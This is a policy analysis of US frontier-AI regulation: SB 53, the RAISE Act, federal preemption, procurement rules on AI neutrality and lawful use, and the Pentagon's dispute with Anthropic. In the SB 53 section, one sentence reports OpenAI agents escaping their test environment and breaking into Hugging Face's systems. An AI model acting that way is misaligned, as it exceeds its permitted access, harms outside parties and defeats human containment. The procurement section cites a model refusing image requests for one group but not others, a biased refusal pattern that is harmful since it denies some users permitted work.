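| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
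| RAISE Act (as amended, from January 2027) | Large developers, on much the same compute and revenue tests as in California | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, oversight by a new state office | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 lets each company choose its own safeguards, but a company can be fined if it fails to follow the framework it has published. This lets a state attorney general enforce the kind of safety commitment companies made in Seoul, though it may also encourage companies to promise less.

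Nolan reported that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53. OpenAI had urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements as a substitute. Andreessen Horowitz, like Sacks, argued that a state law on how companies develop AI would squeeze start-ups and entrench the largest firms. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, found that after technology companies lobbied, legislators weakened the bill and dropped some of its safety and liability provisions. An earlier draft would have required outside audits.

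Clark's reaction to the RAISE Act weakens Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. In June 2025, four months before Sacks made the charge, Clark complained publicly that New York's bill was too broad and that its multimillion-dollar fines could threaten smaller companies. An executive trying to impose costs on small rivals would have had little reason to warn about harm to them. The bill's sponsors answered that it did not apply to small companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the softer version that Hochul signed.

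By autumn 2026 Illinois had a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three states and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute is a think tank that favors free markets and is not part of the safety lobby Krishnan describes.

California's law, SB 53, soon proved narrow. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state told Pho that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. For most kinds of incident, the law requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured, or a catastrophic risk comes about. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

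### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal campaign against such laws had begun before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. Supporters argued that a company could not follow fifty sets of rules and still outpace China. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states to comply. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and some Republican senators worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protected children and musicians.

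The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading advocate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium, and Amodei objected that it "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn but again lacked the support.

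Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened offending states with the loss of some broadband funds. He also asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft a federal law that would replace state rules but leave states free to protect children and decide how their own agencies use AI. The order framed the dispute as one over both competition and ideology. Trump described the patchwork of state laws as a burden on start-ups, and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the ground that it might force AI models to give false answers.

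Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, so the threat did not stop New York, although it may have made a milder bill more attractive.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, which proposed overriding state laws that unduly burden AI and barring states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. The framework opposed a new federal regulator for AI, so it left little to replace what California and New York required of frontier developers.

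Members of Congress began to offer more in exchange for preempting state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write some existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page draft included twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats, labor unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

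Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would still override state AI laws, but would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation on AI companies to take reasonable precautions, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft differs greatly from the 2025 moratorium and is in one respect stricter than any state law at the time, since neither California nor New York can stop a release. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers broadly more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick path to a law.

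As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption law, and the three states' laws stood. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for federal legislation. The parties now differ mainly over what Congress should offer in return for preemption.

### Whom the rules burden

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A rule does this best when complying costs every firm about the same, because a large company spreads the expense over more sales. If Anthropic wanted SB 53 for this purpose, the law should burden small rivals more than it burdens Anthropic.

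The compute threshold is unlikely to affect start-ups. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, before salaries, failed runs and experiments. Newer chips lower the figure, but a company that can pay it is not an ordinary start-up.

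The revenue test protects most smaller developers that cross the compute threshold, though Amodei slightly overstated that protection. A developer above the threshold with revenue below $500 million still has to publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not have to publish a safety framework, and the million-dollar fines apply only to large developers. A new company that builds its product on another company's model has no obligations under SB 53 unless its own additional training brings the total compute over the threshold.

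Costs do fall unevenly among the companies above both thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance takes a small team and some outside lawyers, at $5 million a year. This would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer that had just reached $500 million, and less than a tenth of 1 percent for Anthropic, whose sales were running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote his statement. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, but even a much larger bill would be small beside the cost of training a frontier model. Anthropic also had more experience, having published a safety framework two years before the law required one. But its advantage over its main rivals was slight, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published frameworks by the time SB 53 passed, as they had promised to do in Seoul.

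Sacks has a better argument about where such rules lead. Legislators can lower a threshold, other states can copy a law with changes, and a start-up's investors have to consider what the law will require of it if it succeeds. In California, the Department of Technology must regularly recommend whether to update the definitions. The concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about future laws, and so far New York has moved toward California's thresholds. The evidence does not support his claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state legislation. States were also passing laws on deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and automated hiring, and these had their own sponsors. In May 2024, more than a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Colorado adopted the law that Trump later singled out.

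In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported. He credited rapid progress in algorithms. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which mainly discussed how developers might agree on limits. An Anthropic colleague clarified that the count included reinforcement learning, according to the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. That matters because California's definition counts later training as well as the first run.

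Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic is almost certainly still covered, because a company needs only one model above the threshold. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that the most powerful Claude models, Mythos and Fable, were above it and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus were not. If so, SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a framework and report on its largest models, but not to report on many of the others it sells.

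A threshold at 10^26 thus covers companies that train with enormous amounts of computing power but misses efficient developers whose models may be just as capable. Newsom warned of a similar problem in 2024. The gap also supports a version of the capture charge that Sacks did not make, in which Anthropic backed a threshold that most of its own products would fall below and heavier users of computing power would exceed. The law would then put giants such as OpenAI and xAI at a disadvantage and leave start-ups untouched. There is no sign that Anthropic planned this, and it publishes test results for its models whether or not the law requires them.

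The company's later conduct suggests the opposite. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress. It set the threshold at 10^25 operations, which would cover many more Claude models and many more competitors. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, objected that the "Anthropic-written" bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

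Sacks's objection is much stronger here than it was against SB 53. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* also reported his point that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times more. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens this comparison. If record-setting Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, some frontier models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold, and a regulator who wants to include them has to set it low. A compute threshold can no longer cover every dangerous model while exempting every small company. A revenue floor like California's would exempt most small companies, but it would also exempt any that built something dangerous before earning much money.

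Anthropic's draft was mild in other respects. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* noted that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop one. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said policymakers had asked the company to put its published proposals into legislative language, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries a great deal about AI risk, thought it a very bad sign that the company would offer such weak terms as its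 opening position.

Mowshowitz's complaint is closer than Sacks's to what scholars of AI policy usually mean by capture. For a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences regulation. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. They cited agenda-setting most often, but also lobbying, influence over academics, and companies' control of information. The record in California fits this account fairly well. Lobbyists defeated the strict bill, a softer one lost its audit requirement, and the resulting law relies on companies to describe their own risks.

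People also move between government, research and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, and later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He also co-wrote the Carnegie study on putting the law into practice. The study discloses his move, an adviser's move to OpenAI, and a co-author's move to the California office that receives incident reports. None of this shows that anyone traded advice for a job. People who understand frontier AI are scarce, and companies and governments want to hire the same ones. But if Anthropic has unusual influence over AI law, it probably comes more from this shared pool of experts than from thresholds designed to ruin start-ups.

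### What the accusers stood to gain

Sacks came to the White House from Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm he co-founded. In November 2025, *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, he had sold some holdings, and he denied any conflict of interest. Investors in young companies generally gain from light regulation, so his policy was consistent with both his financial interests and his stated view of the race with China, a view he could have held without any investments.

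Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which fought SB 1047 and SB 53 and later helped fund a super PAC that opposes similar laws. The firm speaks for start-ups, which it calls "little tech", but it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, two of the large developers that these laws cover. On the other side, Hoffman had a stake in Anthropic through Greylock and sat on the board of Microsoft, and he had praised both companies.

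Musk's position is the hardest to classify. He backed SB 1047, the strictest of the bills, when xAI was a young company that the bill might have covered. xAI later signed the safety chapter of the European code but rejected the rest. In October 2025, a year after backing SB 1047, Musk endorsed Sacks's attack on Anthropic, the only major laboratory to support the bill's weaker successor. He may have objected to Anthropic, or to Hoffman, more than to rules about safety testing.

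## Government purchasing rules on ideology and lawful use

By the end of 2026, Congress had still not agreed on rules for AI developers. But a government can set conditions on the AI it buys without a new statute. Starting in July 2025, the Trump administration used its purchasing rules to demand that AI models be politically neutral and that the government be free to use them for any legal purpose.

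### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The White House's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agency heads to buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments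 in the model's outputs.

That ban has a large exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily find out about, so a chatbot with an openly declared conservative or progressive outlook would seem to qualify. Trump directed the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the model's specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts). He also told it to avoid demanding model weights where practical, allow for technical limits, and make suitable exceptions for national security systems. A vendor that broke the terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time would pay for removing its product.

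Trump defined DEI broadly. His definition includes distorting facts about race or sex and manipulating racial representation in a model's outputs, which few people would defend in a reference tool. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars study these concepts and disagree about them, and a truthful model has to be able to explain the disagreement. On a strict reading, the definition therefore makes neutrality conflict with truth-seeking.

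The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but complied for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The image failures led Google to suspend its Gemini model's generation of images of people in February 2024. All three examples show a left-leaning bias. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after the company told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, but Trump did not mention the incident.

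### The budget office's guidance

The White House budget office issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. Its director, Russell Vought, restated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, in which a developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of its product;
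- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and bias test results. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with non-federal rules, such as the European AI Act or state laws like Colorado's against algorithmic discrimination.

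New solicitations had to include the neutrality terms immediately, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. Vought asked agencies to change existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Vought set no test or passing score, so vendors can comply largely through paperwork. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is fair, but Trump had ordered officials to avoid being too prescriptive, and a stricter test would have required an official to decide which answers are neutral.

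The acceptable use policy is the most important item for safety commitments. Vought treated it as information a buyer should have before signing. In the guidance, he did not ask vendors to give up any usage restrictions.

### The Pentagon's two demands

The guidance did not apply to national security systems, and the Department of War (2026) soon took a harder line. In an AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of a model not fully doing what people want.

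The strategy's framing is ideological as well as competitive. In a paragraph headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He wrote that DEI and "social ideology" had no place in the department, and he ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. In the next sentence he demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave one office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and another office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aimed to eliminate.

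A rule against ideological tuning concerns what a model says, while an any-lawful-use clause concerns what a customer may do with it. A developer could meet only one of these demands, either by licensing a politically slanted model for all lawful purposes or by forbidding customers to connect a balanced model to a weapon. Testers can look for political slant by comparing a model's answers, but they can't determine that way whether a supplier should have a say in how an army uses its product.

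The demands overlap when a model refuses a request, because a refusal is both part of the model's output and a way to enforce the developer's usage restrictions. Developers can restrict use through the contract, software around the model (such as classifiers and the system prompt), or training that makes the model more likely to refuse. An any-lawful-use clause removes the contractual restriction. Hegseth's memo doesn't specify whether the vendor must also switch off a filter or retrain the model.

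Grouping the demands on ideology and lawful use together made a limit on weapons look like social ideology. Some limits do reflect political values, as in Amodei's argument about surveillance. But a limit based on a model's unreliability is a technical judgment, so a ban on ideological tuning gives no reason to remove it.

### The civilian contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, tried to write both demands into civilian contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, would have given the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also went further than Hegseth's memo by providing that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor would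 not have to retrain the model or alter its weights.

The agency also restored "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of a dogma and omitted the order's exception for judgments that users can see. A vendor could therefore have satisfied Trump's order through disclosure and still failed to meet the contract's terms. The same draft required vendors to report, within seven days, any change that materially weakened a model's "safety guardrails". The agency evidently wanted guardrails but did not want vendors' own policies to limit what the government could ask.

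Contractors objected, and GSA extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A revised draft followed in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it limited the license to the purposes of the particular contract and the product's commercially available features. It also again dropped the reference to DEI and required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending its contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but wanted further changes.

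More than 75 comments arrived by August, and many focused more on control over models than on politics. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A contractors' coalition wrote that companies in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This is a strong practical objection because a reseller takes no part in training the model.

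GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users want facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause also overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

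California has used its purchasing power in nearly the opposite direction. In March 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state officials to propose certifications in which AI vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance. "Bias" mainly means political slant in the federal rules and unfair treatment of groups of people in California's. One product could pass both reviews, but a federal agency could ask the developer to disclose any change made to satisfy a California regulation.

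### A refusal to plan surveillance

Suppose an analyst at a federal agency asks a model to combine purchased phone-location records with social media posts and plan surveillance of people who attended a protest. The model declines, citing its developer's published policy against domestic surveillance. Suppose also that the agency's lawyers consider the plan legal. An any-lawful-use clause would not entitle the agency to the plan if it were illegal.

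| Rule | Is the refusal bias? | Does the developer's limit stand? | Is the refusal a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 order | Only if the model treats political sides differently | Yes; users can read the policy | No, if the model is even-handed |
| Budget office guidance | Same test | Yes, as part of the acceptable use policy | Only if the agency adds a term of its own |
| Defense strategy | Hardly; a refusal states nothing false | No | Depends on whether the contract promises answers or only permits uses |
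| GSA draft, March 2026 | Arguable, since disclosure is no defense | No | Yes, if a policy or filter causes it; unclear if training does |
| GSA final clause | Possibly, if the model adds a lecture on civil liberties | Not where it conflicts with the clause | Depends on the purpose of the order; the agency can suspend the model anyway |
| California's proposed certification | No | Yes, and it may help the vendor qualify | No |

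A tester could check for bias by repeating the request with a protest from the opposing political side. If the model helps monitor gun-rights marchers but refuses to help monitor climate marchers, it fails the neutrality principle. If it refuses both requests, it is neutral between the parties, although its developer has taken a position on surveillance. The order permits that position because the user can see it.

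Under the March draft, a vendor must switch off a classifier that blocks a request. The ban on refusals seems to apply when the model declines because of its training, but the vendor has no duty to retrain it. A developer that wanted to keep a limit would therefore have had a reason to build it into the model's weights, where the customer would find it hardest to inspect or adjust.

### The argument over neutrality

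The government bases its case on its role as a buyer. In the order, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" private AI models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Civil servants may use a model to summarize evidence or answer the public, and a hidden slant would then affect official work without voters having chosen it. The order also lets a vendor keep its opinions if it discloses them.

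Critics think the test is too vague to be neutral. Brookings asked what a ban on dogmas "such as DEI" means in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms to favor discrimination. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but worried that "ideological content" could become code for whatever officials dislike. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, welcoming GSA's removal of the neutrality language, which she considered unworkable "both technically and contractually". A vendor that cannot tell what the test forbids has an incentive to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes, and the order's definition of DEI gives it a list of things to avoid. The final GSA clause reduces this danger but still lets the government test by its own undefined standard.

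There is decent evidence of the left-leaning slant that worries the government. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant, and it shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral. Other methods give less stable results. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models answered a popular political quiz differently when they could reply freely instead of choosing from fixed options.

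Developers have published their own tests for political bias. In November 2025, Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and scored how evenly they responded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. A month earlier, OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in ordinary use showed political bias. Each company designed its own test and used an AI model to grade the answers. Hickok objects to this kind of self-evaluation. Both tests came after Trump's order and fit the disclosures that Vought later requested, but the timing alone can't show that the order prompted them. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested.

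None of this research shows whether a vendor complied with the order, which forbids *intentional* encoding. A model can lean left because of its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers, without anyone intending it. Measured slant is therefore weak evidence of a violation, though it is a good reason for a buyer to ask questions.

### The argument over a vendor's veto

The government justifies any-lawful-use clauses on grounds of accountability, an argument Trump set out in a national security memorandum in June 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum reinforces a chain of command that runs from the people through the president to the soldier. It requires departments to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system that troops depend on without prior approval. Letting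 a supplier change its policy or model during an operation is clearly dangerous. But that danger is a better argument for banning unapproved changes than for banning limits that both sides accepted before signing.

Critics reply that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The government's lawyers are the first to judge what the law allows, and the law may lag behind AI, as Amodei argued about purchased records. Many of the limits on autonomous weapons come from the department's own policy, which it can rewrite. Trump's memorandum ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, and Crowell & Moring (2026) expected that it might radically change the American approach. The White House promised that national security agencies would never use AI for "unlawful surveillance", which does not rule out legal surveillance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential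 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service".

A developer can still decline to sell, but this protects it only if refusing one contract does not lead to losing its other contracts. The June memorandum makes refusal riskier because it directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. In May, the department had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies for its classified networks. It had already broken with Anthropic, which would not accept the clause.

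## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to accept the any-lawful-use clause in February 2026. Within a week, President Trump ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products, and the Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk. The lawsuits that followed made much of the private negotiation public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic and set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of her account rests on sworn statements by the company's staff, but the government's lawyers had the chance to contest those facts and did not.

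### Claude in the defense agencies

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Amodei said Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and he listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among their uses. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

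Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 its policy for the department permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department granted the clearance and signed the $200 million agreement while both prohibitions were in force.

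Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. For Pentagon work, the court record describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit", although Fortune reported during the dispute that the company also relied on safeguards inside its models. Once Anthropic had handed the finished model to the department or one of its contractors, it could not see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a program that scored prompts for risk, but the program could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets without human approval, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else. It could then have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

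### The two restrictions

In fall 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. The demand came months before Hegseth's January strategy made the any-lawful-use clause a general requirement. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

Anthropic's reason for the weapons restriction was mainly technical. The company had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. In an email on January 15, Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Edge cases are unusual situations that testers may never have tried, and they are common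 in war.

Anthropic had a technical and a political reason for its restriction on surveillance. The technical reason was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", for example when working through databases with little supervision. The political reason was Amodei's argument that the law had fallen behind AI. The technical reason gives the restriction more engineering support than Amodei's public statement suggested, though audits or limits on the data Claude could reach might deal with accidental collection without a ban.

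Anthropic also had a moral objection. It told the court that giving up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would "contradict our deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, so better models could remove most of the objection to them. But a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance easier, so Anthropic would presumably object more to that use.

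Michael considered the limits impractical. He wrote to Amodei that the military draws no line between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). His point has some merit, because the same software might guide an interceptor or an attack. "Mass surveillance" is also vague. An analyst searching the travel records of 10,000 people for one suspect could reasonably wonder whether the ban applied. But these are reasons to define the terms more carefully, which the two men were trying to do. "Lawful" is imprecise too, and Amodei pointed out in the emails that American law permits some domestic surveillance.

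### From emails to an ultimatum

The talks had gone badly from early on. Michael later swore that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that at about the same time, Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States and Claude able to help stop them, and was outraged by his answer.

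If Michael's account of the meeting is right, it is the strongest piece of evidence for the Pentagon, because no military could accept having to call a software company during a missile attack. But the parties could have solved this problem by writing an exception for missile defense into the contract in advance. Michael's later memo claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but Lin found no evidence of this beyond the usage policy and the offer to consider exceptions to it.

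After weeks of silence, Michael wrote in January that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei restated the two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Lin still described the correspondence as respectful throughout. In one message, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

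Meanwhile, both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published the January essay and discussed the subject with *The New York Times* on February 12. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei each complained about the public dispute in their emails.

Suspicion also grew after an unnamed Anthropic executive said something to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael took it as questioning whether the use was proper. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the operation's legality, or something else. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have tried to stop the use, and Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection.

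Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never have a veto. He did not say that Claude was insecure. He ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

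Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). He told Michael that the department's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

### Essential supplier or security threat

Biden had used the Defense Production Act only to make AI developers report on their models. Hegseth might have used it to force Anthropic to "tailor its model to the military's needs", as Axios put it. This could have meant anything from supplying the existing Claude Gov on new terms to training a different model.

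The government could answer Amodei's complaint that the two threats were contradictory by arguing that a product can be essential while its supplier is unreliable, and that the unreliability matters more the more an army depends on the product. Michael seems to have reasoned this way. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports his description of defense leaders realizing how indispensable Anthropic was and how exposed they would be if they lost access. An official told Axios, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them".

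That answer explains a worry about losing Claude but not the designation, because the law defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. An official who believed Anthropic might plant hidden faults in its software would be reckless to force the company to write more of it. Hegseth's eventual order had the same problem. He chose the designation but told Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months, and in late March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

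### From "woke" company to supply chain risk

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted that the country would never let "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how the military fights. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" who wanted to make the Department of War "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

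Hegseth followed a little over an hour later, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long worried about AI. He mentioned "Silicon Valley ideology" and promised a move to "a better and more patriotic service". He also called the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with it, a decision he described as final.

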